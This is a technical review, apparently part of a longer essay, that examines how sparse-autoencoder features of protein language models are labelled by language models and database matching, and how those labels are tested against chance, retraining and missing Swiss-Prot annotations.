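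"Beta barrel" and Claude's label, "binding loops", could both be right. A domain annotation in Swiss-Prot covers an unbroken stretch of the chain, so the entry for the barrel includes the loops between its strands. If f/1503 fired only on loops, its F1 would still be high, because all its active residues would lie inside the annotation and one active residue per domain is enough for full recall. "Beta barrel" would then name the domain, and "binding loops" would name the part of it where the feature fires. But the F1 would be equally high if the feature fired only on strands, and then Claude's label would be wrong.

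The description's correlation of 0.73 doesn't settle the question either, because every protein with the barrel's strands also has its loops. Claude would make almost the same predictions if the description said "strands". Knowing only that the feature fires on TonB-dependent receptors and on no other proteins would give a correlation of 0.71 in the idealised sample.

Claude could have compared the activated positions with the annotated strands and binding sites, because its table contained all of them. It could also have relied on general knowledge, since biologists have written a good deal about how these receptors catch nutrients with their outer loops. The sentence would read the same either way. To find out which label is right, someone would have to count how many active residues lie in annotated strands across a few dozen receptors.

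Feature f/4616 is one of the three that fire on the glycines of collagen repeats. Claude's summary also includes motifs that bind GTP, a relative of ATP, which is plausible because those motifs are rich in glycine too. If the addition is right, the summary covers a second group of proteins that someone looking at the strongest examples would have missed. The feature still scored 0.76 in the test, so the addition did little harm to the score even if it is wrong.

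### Would the records predict as well on their own?

Claude bases its predictions on both the description and the Swiss-Prot records, so a single correlation can't show how much each contributes. Simon and Zou report no control in which Claude sees the records without a description. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) describes a different kind of test in which Claude was given nearby Swiss-Prot annotations, and it lists the lack of a run without them as a limitation.

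Even without a description, Claude could use the protein records to guess which proteins activate a feature, because of how Simon and Zou chose the proteins. Claude gets all 38 test proteins in one table. For a Nudix feature such as f/9390, the ten proteins that activate it most strongly are likely to be Nudix hydrolases, while the ten inactive ones are a random mixture. Ten enzymes with the same family name stand out in that table, so Claude could guess that the feature responds to them. If it predicted 1 for those ten and 0 for the rest, it would score about 0.75.

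Running the test with another feature's description would show how much of the score depends on having the right one. Another useful comparison would use no language model and give each test protein the activation of its closest relative in the first table. For a feature that responds to a protein family, many test proteins will have a close relative in that table, because both sets come from the same 50,000 proteins. If predictions from Claude's description were no more accurate than this, the description would have identified the family but not what the feature responds to within it.

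The records may also not be independent of one another. A review of InterPLM on PREreview, a platform for public reviews of preprints, raises this point about f/9046. According to Claude's description, the feature identifies glycosyltransferases that use sugars attached to UDP, a carrier molecule. For most of the proteins that activate it, the only evidence of this in their records is text, without annotated binding sites. The reviewers ask where that text comes from and whether the proteins have very similar sequences. If curators inferred the function of many proteins from one well-studied relative, the table repeats one observation many times, and the description is supported only by that relative.

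Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, used a procedure that partly avoids the problem. They labelled ESM-2's neurons rather than SAE features. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, proposed several descriptions of each neuron based on the proteins that activated the neuron most strongly. They trained a second model to predict a neuron's activation on other proteins from a description of the neuron and each protein's sequence and recorded properties. For each neuron, they then kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the measured activations.

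All the candidate descriptions for a neuron are scored on the same proteins and records, so differences between their scores come from the wording. The correlation is therefore a fair way to choose among candidates. But it is a poor measure of how good the chosen description is, because the second model could have learned to predict activations partly from the sequence and the recorded properties.

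Some details in Banerjee and colleagues' labels are also true but useless. GPT-4.1-nano described one neuron as responding to proteins "with tryptophan synthase activity and negative gravy scores". GRAVY is the average tendency of a protein's residues to repel water, and a negative score is normal for a protein that dissolves in water. Tryptophan synthases are soluble enzymes, so mentioning the negative score adds almost nothing. GPT-4.1-nano had been instructed to report properties that stay the same across the strongest examples, and related proteins share many properties.

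### Descriptions of whole proteins

Database records also shaped the descriptions Claude wrote for Gujral and colleagues. One example from MIT is a feature that detects proteins involved in carrying ions or amino acids across membranes, particularly the plasma membrane around the cell.

A biologist could use this description to guess what kind of protein activates the feature, but not to find the residues where it is active. The feature might respond to the pore, a membrane-spanning helix, or a loop that these transporters share. The phrase "ions or amino acids" may also mean that Claude combined two groups of proteins that have something else in common.

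MIT reports that the features most often encoded protein families and certain functions, including metabolic and biosynthetic processes. This agrees with other evidence that family features are common. But Claude could only identify the kinds of property it had for comparison, and the ones MIT names (molecular function, family and cellular location) all describe whole proteins. Comparing features with these properties would not have shown that a feature represented the end of a helix, for example. MIT's account gives no figure for how often the descriptions were right.

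Silberg and colleagues combine descriptions with database matching and structural alignment, which makes errors easier to notice. If Claude or another model describes a feature as a compact binding motif, but the regions where the feature fires have no structural similarity, one of the two results needs to be rechecked. Structural alignment can also support descriptions for proteins that have no database records, which the InterPLM test can't do.

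A language model's description of a feature can be more specific than any database category without being more accurate. For example, replacing "glycosyltransferase" with the name of a particular sugar-binding loop makes the label more useful only if the feature fires on that loop. Checking this requires comparing the positions where the feature fires with the positions of the loop.

### Newer models and complete coverage

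GPT-5's descriptions cover the whole ESMC dictionary. Besides the structural motifs, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* counts 2,984 features for binding sites, 2,254 for domains, 1,938 for membrane association, 1,431 for disordered regions and 1,189 for catalytic function. The 11 categories it names account for all but 271 features.

In the best layer of InterPLM, only a quarter of the features have a Swiss-Prot match. A program that matches features to concepts leaves a feature unlabelled when nothing fits, but a language model will normally write a plausible sentence about any table of proteins, even if the feature has no consistent meaning. GPT-5's higher coverage is therefore not evidence that its labels are better.

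The ESMC study offers an informal check. It ranks the features by how much they reveal about an enzyme's class before looking at their descriptions. The most informative feature for hydrolases, which use water to split molecules, has a description that mentions the arrangement of residues at their active site. For oxidoreductases, which transfer electrons, the top feature's description mentions segments that bind NAD(P)H, a molecule that carries electrons for them. The ranking doesn't use the descriptions, so this agreement is some evidence that they are accurate. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because GPT-5 wrote the descriptions from proteins in Swiss-Prot, which is also the source of the enzyme classes.

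In the study's main result, a simple classifier assigned 78.9% of enzymes to the correct one of 161 subclasses, based on which features were among the 64 most active in each protein. The classifier did not use any of GPT-5's 16,384 descriptions, so its accuracy is not evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

Sal Candido, first author of the ESMC paper, describes a use that does depend on the wording. In an interview for Benchling's *Behind the Model*, he says that an AI agent can make "pretty good hypotheses" about an uncharacterized protein's function from the descriptions of the features that fire on it, but that the paper doesn't go into this. An easy controlled test would be to give the agent real descriptions for some proteins of known function and shuffled ones for others. The difference in its success would measure how informative the descriptions are.

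### Checking a description claim by claim

Jedryszek and Crook tested directly whether individual statements in the descriptions are true. They studied Boltz-1, an open-source model that, like AlphaFold, predicts protein structures, so their results may not carry over to protein language models. Their SAE has 2,048 features and comes from layer 20 of the 48 in the model's trunk. They counted a feature as firing at a residue if its activation there reached 60% of its maximum.

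Researchers first tested whether each feature's examples have anything in common, without using descriptions. In each trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, saw five short stretches of protein and had to pick the one where the feature doesn't fire. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Among 141 features that fire fairly rarely, Claude chose correctly in at least half of the trials for 17.

Claude seems to have relied mostly on which amino acids were highlighted. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36.3% of all 5,640 trials, compared with 34.3% for Claude. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude, 16 also passed with the rule. Claude also saw the protein names and up to five nearby annotations for each stretch, but they gave it no overall advantage. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same amino acid highlighted, so that the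 judge has to use the context.

The result also depended heavily on how much Claude was allowed to write. On 20 control features for single amino acids, Claude was right only 17% of the time with a limit of 16 tokens (about a dozen words), but 97% of the time with a limit of 512. A failure in such a test may therefore come from the test's settings rather than the feature.

In a separate step, Claude wrote a one-sentence description of each of the 17 features that passed. Jedryszek and Crook split each description into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its context. For a description such as "fires on zinc-coordination residues", the context is an annotated zinc-binding site. They chose the matching database category by hand before calculating any results, so they could not pick the category that fitted best.

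The test for each context included only residues of the relevant amino acid. A made-up example shows why. Suppose a sample of 100,000 residues includes 1,500 cysteines, and 150 of those cysteines are the only residues that bind zinc. A feature that fires on every cysteine and no other residues has no preference for zinc binding. But 10% of the residues where it fires bind zinc, compared with 0.15% of all residues, so it looks 67 times enriched. Among cysteines alone, its enrichment is 1, which correctly indicates no preference.

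| Claim | Features where it held |
|---|---|
| The amino acid | 17 of 17 |
| The context, wherever testable | 11 of 16 |
| The context, for features limited to a small share of their amino acid's occurrences | 9 of 10 |
| The context, for features that respond more generally to their amino acid | 2 of 6 |

Claude's perfect score for amino acids is unsurprising because they were highlighted in its input. A biologist would want to know the contexts, but nearly a third of them failed. Most failures concern features that respond to an amino acid in many contexts, though only weakly in some. "Lysine" might be a complete description of such a feature. But every example given to Claude has some annotation nearby, and in a small set a few examples will share one by chance. Claude then adds that annotation to the description as a context, which makes the description less accurate.

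When Jedryszek and Crook left out the proteins that Claude had seen, none of the verdicts changed, so the successful descriptions weren't just summaries of those proteins. When they excluded a broader set of proteins, two features could no longer be tested and a third no longer passed.

Because the sample is small (11 successes out of 16), the true success rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 89%. The result also applies only to the 12% of examined features that passed the intruder test, and descriptions of the other 88% might well be worse. Some of the five failed descriptions may be correct but have failed because the data contained too few annotated residues.

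Even a confirmed description can omit how often a feature fails to fire on what it describes. One feature fires on the histidine of the HRD motif, three residues (histidine, arginine, aspartate) in the catalytic loop of kinases. Its enrichment among histidines was 114-fold, and in proteins with the motif it fired on no other histidine. But it fired on only 9 of the 23 HRD motifs in the data. "Fires on the HRD histidine" is correct for the places where the feature fires, but most readers would wrongly infer that it fires on every HRD histidine. Enrichment, like precision, doesn't measure how many motifs a feature misses, so a description also needs a measure of recall.

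The same approach would work for f/1503. Claude's summary implies that, within TonB-dependent barrels, residues where the feature activates are in the outer loops more often than other residues are. Because this comparison is made within the barrel, activating in the right protein would not by itself count as support for the summary.

To check the claims, Jedryszek and Crook translated every description into a database category by hand. They also looked for ways to decide which features are worth describing. One filter kept features for which at least half of the residues they fire on are the same amino acid. It selected 25 of the 141 features, including 14 of the 17 that passed the intruder test. They devised the filter after seeing the results on these features, so it needs testing on others. It would also miss features that fire on several amino acids in one structural setting, for which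 a description would be most useful.

### What descriptions of text features leave out

Language models' descriptions of text features also have weaknesses, even though anybody can read the examples. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reviews evidence that these descriptions are often superficial summaries of text that happens to occur together, and that giving the describing model more context can make them vaguer. Extra context may be an even bigger problem for proteins, because each row of a table like Simon and Zou's contains an entire Swiss-Prot record.

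Liu and Deng's main objection is that a description of when a feature fires leaves out its effect on the model's output. They calculate this effect from the model's weights, without any examples. To find which words a feature makes more likely, they multiply its decoder vector by the matrix that turns the model's last vector into word scores. For one feature of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, the top words include "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice", and a reader can name the feature from that list alone.

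Liu and Deng found such a coherent group of words at the top for about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models they studied. The share depends on cut-offs that they set after inspecting examples. Another language model, which judged the word lists without seeing this classification, mostly agreed with it. Many of the remaining features may do something that no list of words would capture, such as directing the model's attention from one position to another. A description of the passages where such a feature fires could be accurate without explaining what the feature does.

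This shortcut would be less helpful for a protein model, because it would only rank the twenty possible amino acids for each feature. Glycine would probably be at or near the top for both f/4616, the collagen feature, and f/6581, which fires on glycine almost everywhere, so the rankings would not reveal the repeat that distinguishes the collagen feature.

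## Could a label be an accident of chance or of the test?

Simon and Zou's matching procedure makes about 22 million comparisons for each layer, and a search of that size will produce some good scores by luck, which statisticians call the multiple-comparisons problem. If a meaningless comparison had only a one-in-a-million chance of an F1 above 0.5, about 22 would still score that high in every layer, and their scores alone would not distinguish them from real matches.

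Accidental labels are most likely for rare concepts. Among the concepts that qualified by their number of domains, the smallest had 11 domains in the first half of the proteins. If a feature exceeds the cut-off at only four residues, each in a different one of those domains, its precision is 1, its recall is 4/11 and its F1 is 0.53. Four unrelated residues would hardly ever fall in the same rare concept. But if the feature fires on four closely related proteins, any rare annotation they share could become its label.

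### What new proteins can rule out

If 22 comparisons pass by accident in the first half of the proteins and each has a one-in-a-million chance of passing again in the second, the expected number that pass both is 0.00002. Accidental passes that depend on related proteins are harder to remove, because both halves can contain members of the same family.

Near-copies also make weak evidence look strong. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) uses a test that shows how. It compares sequences that have some property with sequences that lack it, and checks whether each of 16,384 features fires in more of the first group than chance would predict:

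$$Z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{PK}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of sequences, $P$ the number with the property, $K$ the number in which the feature fires, $a$ the number that have the property and activate the feature, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation expected by chance. Suppose 100 sequences have the property and 100 don't, and a feature fires in 30 of the first group and 10 of the second. Chance alone would give an average of 20 in the first group, so $Z$ is 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0004. Now suppose the sequences come in families of ten near-copies, and the feature fires in three of the ten families with the property and one of the ten without. Counting each family once lowers $Z$ to 1.1, which could easily happen by chance.

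Setlur and colleagues reduce this problem by taking one protein per cluster. But their clusters group two proteins only if the alignment also covers at least 80% of both sequences. A 150-residue domain that makes up all of one protein covers only 37.5% of a 400-residue protein that also contains it. The two proteins can therefore stay in separate clusters and both enter the sample, even if their copies of the domain are identical.

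The way researchers prepare the sequences can also produce a false label. The study of disordered regions cuts its sequences out of longer proteins, which gives each one two artificial ends. A feature that responds to the end of a chain could fire there and look like a feature for disorder. The study therefore discards features whose peak lies within two residues of an end in at least half the cases where they fire.

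Proteins held back from the same database are still an easier test than data someone else chose. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for DNA models, retests a published label. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 had linked SAE feature f/19746 to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial ones. On the benchmark's genomes, the feature sometimes fired cleanly on the prophages, but in other cases it was noisy or fired outside them. After a clustering step, its predictions had an average Matthews correlation of 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's vectors. The label was therefore far better than chance, but the feature was less reliable than the name "prophage" suggests.

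### Scrambling the model, or leaving the dictionary untrained

A label that holds on new proteins might still reflect something simple in the sequences, such as which amino acid is at each position. Simon and Zou tested for this by shuffling the numbers within each weight and bias tensor of ESM-2-8M, which destroys what the model learned but keeps its architecture. They trained SAEs on the scrambled model's vectors and matched the features to Swiss-Prot as before.

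None of the scrambled network's features matched a biological concept, but hundreds matched a single type of amino acid. Even a scrambled network receives a different input for glycine than for cysteine, so its vectors still differ between amino acids. A feature for cysteine could have matched "disulfide bond", since only cysteines form these bonds, but none did. Amino-acid identity alone is therefore not enough to explain the biological matches in the real model.

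The comparison was slightly uneven, because Simon and Zou chose from six training settings per layer for the scrambled model and twenty SAEs for the real one. The wider search would help the real model somewhat, but it could hardly explain why the real model had 2,548 matches and the scrambled one had none.

This control shows that the labels depend on what the protein model has learned, but not whether they also depend on training the SAE. Arbitrary directions in a trained model's vectors might match some concepts too. *RumiFold* tests for this with an untrained dictionary of the same size. The study compares the SAEs' 16,384 features with 562 residue-level and 8,714 protein-level concepts, using 100,000 proteins. That is about 152 million pairs, nearly seven times as many as in InterPLM, so a fixed F1 threshold would risk letting through more chance matches. The study therefore labels a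 feature only if it predicts a concept on held-out proteins better than the untrained dictionary does.

By this rule, 13.7% of the trained features have a label, compared with 1.1% of those in the untrained dictionary. If the trained dictionary picked up accidental labels at the same rate, about 8% of its labels would be accidental. The best matches are very unlikely to be accidental. For example, one feature picks out the histidines that bind ubiquinone, a molecule that carries electrons, with an F1 of 0.96.

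An untrained dictionary can do much better in other settings. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds one directly from the output matrix of Gemma 3-4B, a language model, and uses its features to classify documents. With 50 features per class, this dictionary did as well as trained SAEs at three of the four layers tested. The dictionary is not random, and the classifier combines 50 features, whereas a label describes only one. Still, the result is a reason to run the control each time instead of assuming that an untrained dictionary will fail.

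### Why shuffling single residues is lenient

Setlur and colleagues shuffle each protein's active residues 100 times and recalculate the score each time. If none of the shuffles reaches the real score, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

At that level, about 100 of 10,240 meaningless features would pass, so Setlur and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $i$ for which

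$$p_{(i)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{i}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of features tested. All features up to that rank count as significant, and on average no more than 5% of them should be false discoveries. For geometry in layer 4, where about 9,500 features pass, that allows for up to 475.

With only 100 shuffles, the correction is coarse. No feature can pass unless at least 2,028 features have the lowest possible p-value. Once most features pass, the p-value limit rises to about 0.046, so a feature can count as significant even if three of the 100 shuffles score as well as the real data. Setlur and colleagues suggest that future work use tests with finer resolution.

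Their main test also favors the real data, because they train each geometric classifier on the real active residues and don't retrain it for the shuffled ones. When they repeated the test for layer 4 with a new classifier for every shuffle, the number of significant features fell by only about 0.3%.

A more serious problem is that the shuffle breaks up stretches of active residues. Many features fire on several residues in a row, and annotations such as domains also cover unbroken stretches. Suppose a protein has 300 residues, an annotation covers 60 in a row, and a feature fires on ten in a row, all inside the annotation. If the shuffle scatters the ten active residues separately, the chance that they all land in the annotation is about one in 19 million. But if the ten stay together, 51 of their 291 possible positions lie entirely inside the annotation, so the chance is about one in six.

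Shuffling single residues counts the stretch as ten separate pieces of evidence when it is closer to one. Most of the geometric measurements also barely change from one residue to the next, because the windows around two neighbouring residues share 20 of their 21 positions.

A stricter shuffle would keep the stretches intact by sliding a protein's whole activation pattern along the chain by a random distance, with the part that runs off one end reappearing at the other. This preserves the length of each stretch and the spacing between stretches, including the three-residue repeat of the collagen features. A second option, similar to Jedryszek and Crook's tests, is to exchange activations only between residues with the same amino acid. That would show whether geometry predicts which glycines a glycine feature fires on.

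The choice of shuffle matters most for weak labels. Keeping ten-residue stretches intact during the shuffle would make chance scores vary about three times as much, so a result five standard deviations above chance would become one about 1.6 standard deviations above it. A strong match that recurs in twenty unrelated proteins would pass either test, so features with a high PR-AUC are probably safe. Many of the weak geometric associations might fail the stricter one.

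### From one in seven to nine in ten

Even a perfect shuffle would only show that an association exists, not that it is strong. Suppose an annotation covers 10% of all residues and 12% of the 10,000 residues where a feature fires. If those residues were independent, 12% would be more than six standard deviations above the 10% expected by chance. Yet 88% of them would lie outside the annotation, so the annotation would be a poor label for the feature.

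This distinction explains most of the disagreement between published shares of labelled features:

| Features | Rule for a label | Comparison with chance | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding model's memory, *RumiFold* | Predicts a Swiss-Prot concept better than an untrained dictionary | Untrained dictionary, 1.1% | 13.7% |
| ESMC vectors, *RumiFold* | Same | Same | 21.3% |
| ESM-2-8M, best layer, Simon and Zou | F1 above 0.5 for a Swiss-Prot concept, twice | Scrambled model, no biological matches | 25% |
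| ESM-2-8M, layer 4, Setlur and colleagues | Significant for geometry, with PR-AUC above 0.3 | Shuffled residues | 17% |
| ESM-2-8M, layer 4, Setlur and colleagues | Significant for a residue-level InterPro annotation | Shuffled residues | 61.5% |
| ESM-2-8M, layers 2, 4 and 6, Setlur and colleagues | Significant by any of five methods | Shuffled residues | 86.5%, 93.5% and 94.6% |

The fourth row and the layer 4 figure in the last row describe the same dictionary, so changing only the rule can change the share this much.

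The remaining differences have several causes. A longer list of concepts gives each feature more chances to match. Features that fire more often also give a significance test more data. In Setlur and colleagues' layer 4, an average of 252 features are active at each residue, compared with 64 in *RumiFold*'s SAEs.

The denominators differ as well. *RumiFold* counts only live features, meaning those that fire at all. If half of a dictionary were dead, 13.7% of live features would be 6.9% of the whole. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that, with the same SAE settings, over 80% of features were dead in early layers of the protein model ESM3, but under 20% in later ones. The choice of denominator matters less for Setlur and colleagues' SAEs, where at most 580 of the 10,240 features in a layer were dead.

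A label's score can also be too low, because a correct activation counts as a false positive if Swiss-Prot is missing the annotation. Suppose a feature fires once in each of 100 proteins, always on the same real motif. If 30 of the motifs have no annotation, precision is 0.7 and the F1 is 0.82. If 70 have none, the F1 is 0.46 and the feature gets no label. *RumiFold* describes its label scores as lower bounds for this reason.

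Missing annotations can also make a score too high, because a feature's recall doesn't drop when it fails to fire on a motif that nobody has annotated. Geometric labels avoid this problem because a program can measure the shape of the chain around every residue in a predicted structure, even if nobody has studied the protein. This is another reason they cover more features than database labels do.

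### Would the label survive retraining?

All the tests so far examine a dictionary that already exists. SAE training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed, and a different seed produces a different dictionary. If a labelled feature appeared with only one seed, its label would describe an accident of that training run.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with different random seeds on language models. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across seeds. The usual method for identifying shared features, which *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes in detail, pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one using the cosine between their decoder vectors, and counts a pair as the same feature if the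 cosine exceeds 0.7.

Other studies of this kind have found that anywhere from almost none to a clear majority of features are stable. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), between 1.1% and 3.9% of features had a unique match at a cosine similarity of 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when 64 features could be active at once, about 64% were stable. The share fell to 56% when 128 could be active and to almost none when 256 could. The shares for 64 and 128 active features also rose steeply with the amount of training data. There is therefore no general rate of stability to apply to protein features.

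Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. InterPLM.ai and Geopedia are built on the first type, InterProt and the ESM Atlas on the second. If this holds for proteins, the features in InterPLM.ai and Geopedia should be easier to reproduce.

Unstable features may also matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of unstable features can still represent something real, because SAEs with different seeds can divide one pattern in the model into different sets of features, much as the same position on a map can be described by distances north and east or by distances north-east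 and south-east.

A concept can therefore reappear with another seed even when the individual features don't. Simon and Zou's SAE has three features for the glycines in collagen repeats. Another seed might produce two or five, none with the same decoder vector as f/4616, and a reader would still find "collagen glycine" in the new dictionary. Conversely, two features with similar vectors could get different labels. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, leaves open whether a matched feature keeps its label with another seed.

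How researchers train an SAE affects which concepts its features can be labelled with. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 Swiss-Prot concepts had at least one ESM3 feature with an F1 above 0.7. A dictionary of 2,048 features covered 61 concepts, and one four times as large covered 73. Subtracting the average vector before training, which prevents most features from dying, raised these counts to 100 and 127. A concept may therefore have no feature in an atlas because of how the SAE was trained, rather than because the protein model hasn't learned it.

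No published study seems to have retrained a protein SAE with a new seed and compared the labels. The closest evidence is in *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models*, where Steenwyk compared SAE features from two models, ESM-2 and ESM-3, and found that 78% converged, against 14.2% in a shuffled comparison. This suggests that many protein features don't depend on a single training run. However, both models learned from many of the same protein families, and two features can agree on a family without supporting a more specific label.

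InterPLM.ai and Geopedia would allow a more direct check. They cover the same protein model with SAEs of the same type and size, trained separately on different proteins. A researcher could pair the features by cosine similarity, apply one labelling rule to both sets, and count how many pairs get the same label.

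## When a feature fires on an unlabelled protein, is the label wrong or the database incomplete?

Suppose a feature labelled "zinc finger" fires strongly on a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry doesn't mention one. Database matching counts this as an error, and the label may be wrong. But the protein could also have a zinc finger that no curator has recorded, or the feature could respond to something broader, such as any small metal-binding loop.

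The unlabelled proteins that activate a feature often help to show why it fires on them. If a feature is labelled "zinc finger" and curators missed a few zinc fingers, there should be only a few of these proteins, and they should closely resemble the annotated ones around the residues where the feature fires. If the feature responds to a broader pattern, many of the unlabelled proteins will share some other annotation, like the various beta barrels that activate two of the features labelled "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel". If the label is wrong, the unlabelled proteins may have nothing to do with zinc fingers.

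Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, measured how many apparent errors come from missing annotations. They used linear probes to detect helices and strands from the internal vectors of the structure-prediction model Boltz-1. They scored the probes against Swiss-Prot, which leaves most residues without a helix or strand annotation, and against DSSP, a program that assigns every residue in a structure to a helix, a strand or neither.

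| | Helix | Strand |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against DSSP | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| F1 against Swiss-Prot | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| False positives against Swiss-Prot that DSSP confirms | 90% | 61% |
| The same share among all unannotated residues | 36% | 10% |

Most of the apparent errors were therefore correct. If a probe had picked unannotated residues at random, DSSP would have confirmed 36% of its helices, so 90% is far above chance. For strands, 39% of the apparent errors were errors by DSSP's standard. These rates may not apply to other concepts or to SAE features. Swiss-Prot's helix and strand annotations depend on experimental structures, which most proteins lack, so they are probably less complete than its annotations of well-known domains.

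### Three possible gaps in Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou give three examples of InterPLM features that seem to reveal missing annotations. The clearest is f/939, which fires on one conserved residue of the Nudix box. Every protein that strongly activated it had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, except B2GFH1. In B2GFH1, the region around the residue where the feature fires closely resembles the annotated motifs, and the protein's InterPro entry refers to a Nudix motif.

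InterPro confirms that B2GFH1 has the motif somewhere, which makes a missing annotation the best explanation. To confirm the location, one could compare the sequence around the active residue with the usual pattern of the Nudix box:

```
GxxxxxExxxxxxxREUxEExGU
```

Here x is any residue and U is a bulky, water-repelling one such as leucine. A match at the right position would settle whether the label fits, but not which reaction the protein carries out. A laboratory would have to purify the protein and test it on candidate molecules to identify the reaction.

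Feature f/436 fires on a stretch of about 80 residues in peptidase S1 domains, which are found in protein-cutting enzymes such as chymotrypsin. Simon and Zou found a protein that activates the feature but has no S1 annotation in Swiss-Prot. InterPro confirms that the domain is present. But an S1 domain usually has well over 200 residues, so the activation covers only part of it and can't show where the domain begins and ends. A curator could compare the active stretch with the start and end positions InterPro lists for its domain matches.

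Having the domain doesn't prove that the protein cuts other proteins. Haptoglobin, a blood protein, belongs to the same family but has lost the catalytic residues. A curator could check whether the new protein has the three residues that do the cutting in chymotrypsin. If it does, an activity test would show whether the protein is a working enzyme.

The third example, the glycosyltransferase feature f/9046, is more speculative. In one of the proteins that activate it, the residues where the feature fires are next to annotated binding sites for magnesium and a UDP-linked sugar, UDP-GlcNAc. Simon and Zou used these sites to propose binding sites in a second protein, which has glycosyltransferase activity but no annotated sites.

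The second protein's known activity makes it likely that the protein binds a sugar donor, but doesn't show where the donor binds or whether it is UDP-GlcNAc. The feature also fires beside the binding residues, so the proposal depends on the spacing being the same in both proteins. Simon and Zou acknowledge that their suggestions need further validation. Comparing the two structures would show whether the proposed residues line the same pocket. Stronger evidence would be an experimental structure with UDP-GlcNAc and magnesium bound, or a finding that mutating the proposed residues weakens binding while the protein still folds.

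### Would a similarity search have found the same gaps?

The standard way to fill such gaps is to search a database for similar sequences with the program BLAST and compare the annotations of the closest matches. The reviewers on PREreview thought BLAST could probably annotate the proteins Simon and Zou had found. They asked why B2GFH1 had no annotation, whether BLAST had failed on it, and whether it had an automatic annotation in TrEMBL, the part of UniProt that curators haven't reviewed. The preprint doesn't report a BLAST search for any of the three examples.

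UniProt moves a protein's entry out of TrEMBL when curators add it to Swiss-Prot, which answers the question about TrEMBL. The broader objection is sound, though, because InterPro assigns most of its annotations automatically, using models of known families. Its entries for B2GFH1 and the S1 protein show that existing tools could find both the motif and the domain. The two features therefore revealed omissions in Swiss-Prot but no new biology. The binding sites proposed from f/9046 would add more, but unlike the motif and the domain, they have not been independently confirmed.

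Features would be most useful where similarity searches fail. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* compares the two approaches on 974 enzymes. BLAST, a similarity search, assigned 80.5% to the correct subclass. A classifier that used only which features were active got 78.9% right, and one that also used the strength of the activations got 85.6%.

BLAST found no match for 123 of the enzymes, but it was right for about 92% of the rest. For 62.1% of the 123 without a match, the correct subclass was among the feature classifier's top five predictions. This would be an advantage over BLAST, but the study's figures are inconsistent. It reports an overall top-five accuracy of 88.5%, but its breakdown by sequence similarity implies about 70%.

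Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* reports a similar advantage on proteins from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A probe trained on ESM-2's vectors sorted proteins into broad roles, such as building the tail or packaging DNA. On proteins of known function with no detectable relatives, it was right 60% of the time, compared with about 16% for standard look-up methods. The vectors therefore contain information that a similarity search misses. But both results come from combining many numbers or features, so they don't show that a single labelled feature is enough to annotate a protein.

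### From single examples to thousands of proteins

Silberg and colleagues automatically searched for proteins with a recognizable structural motif but no corresponding database label, and identified at least 491 missing CATH topology annotations. Topology, the third level of the CATH hierarchy (2.40.170 in the code 2.40.170.20), groups domains with the same overall fold, whether or not they share an ancestor.

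CATH has such gaps because it relies on sequence to classify proteins that have no experimental structure. According to *CATHe*, fewer than 1% of known protein sequences have one. CATH classifies the domains in those structures, then builds a statistical model of each superfamily's sequences to find more members. These models have labelled more than 150 million domain sequences, but they can miss a domain whose sequence has changed too much, even if its fold is the same.

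Structural similarity is better evidence for the 491 annotations than activation alone, because it can reveal relatives that the sequence models miss. The annotations are still automatic proposals, and even a correct topology wouldn't establish what the protein does. To check them, a curator could compare each complete domain with CATH's experimental structures. The curator could also compare the annotations with the CATH categories that researchers have assigned, based on shape, to many domains in AlphaFold's predicted structures.

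Silberg and colleagues also applied their features to metagenomic proteins, which are known only from environmental DNA. The 615 features that were structurally consistent in these proteins linked at least 8,077 of them to characterized proteins. They say that search time doesn't grow with the size of the database, and that each match comes with information about the feature behind it. A match gives biologists a known protein to compare with the unknown one, although similar structure in one region doesn't guarantee similar function.

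Setlur and colleagues tested whether their geometric labels also hold on metagenomic proteins. They used the classifiers trained on Swiss-Prot proteins, without retraining, to predict where each feature fires in 50,000 metagenomic families.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that fire on these families | 63.6% | 77.8% | 91.0% |
| Features with a median PR-AUC above 0.5 | 1.65% (169) | 3.67% (376) | 4.10% (420) |
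| Families where at least one feature has a PR-AUC above 0.5 | 4.7% | 7.8% | 16.2% |

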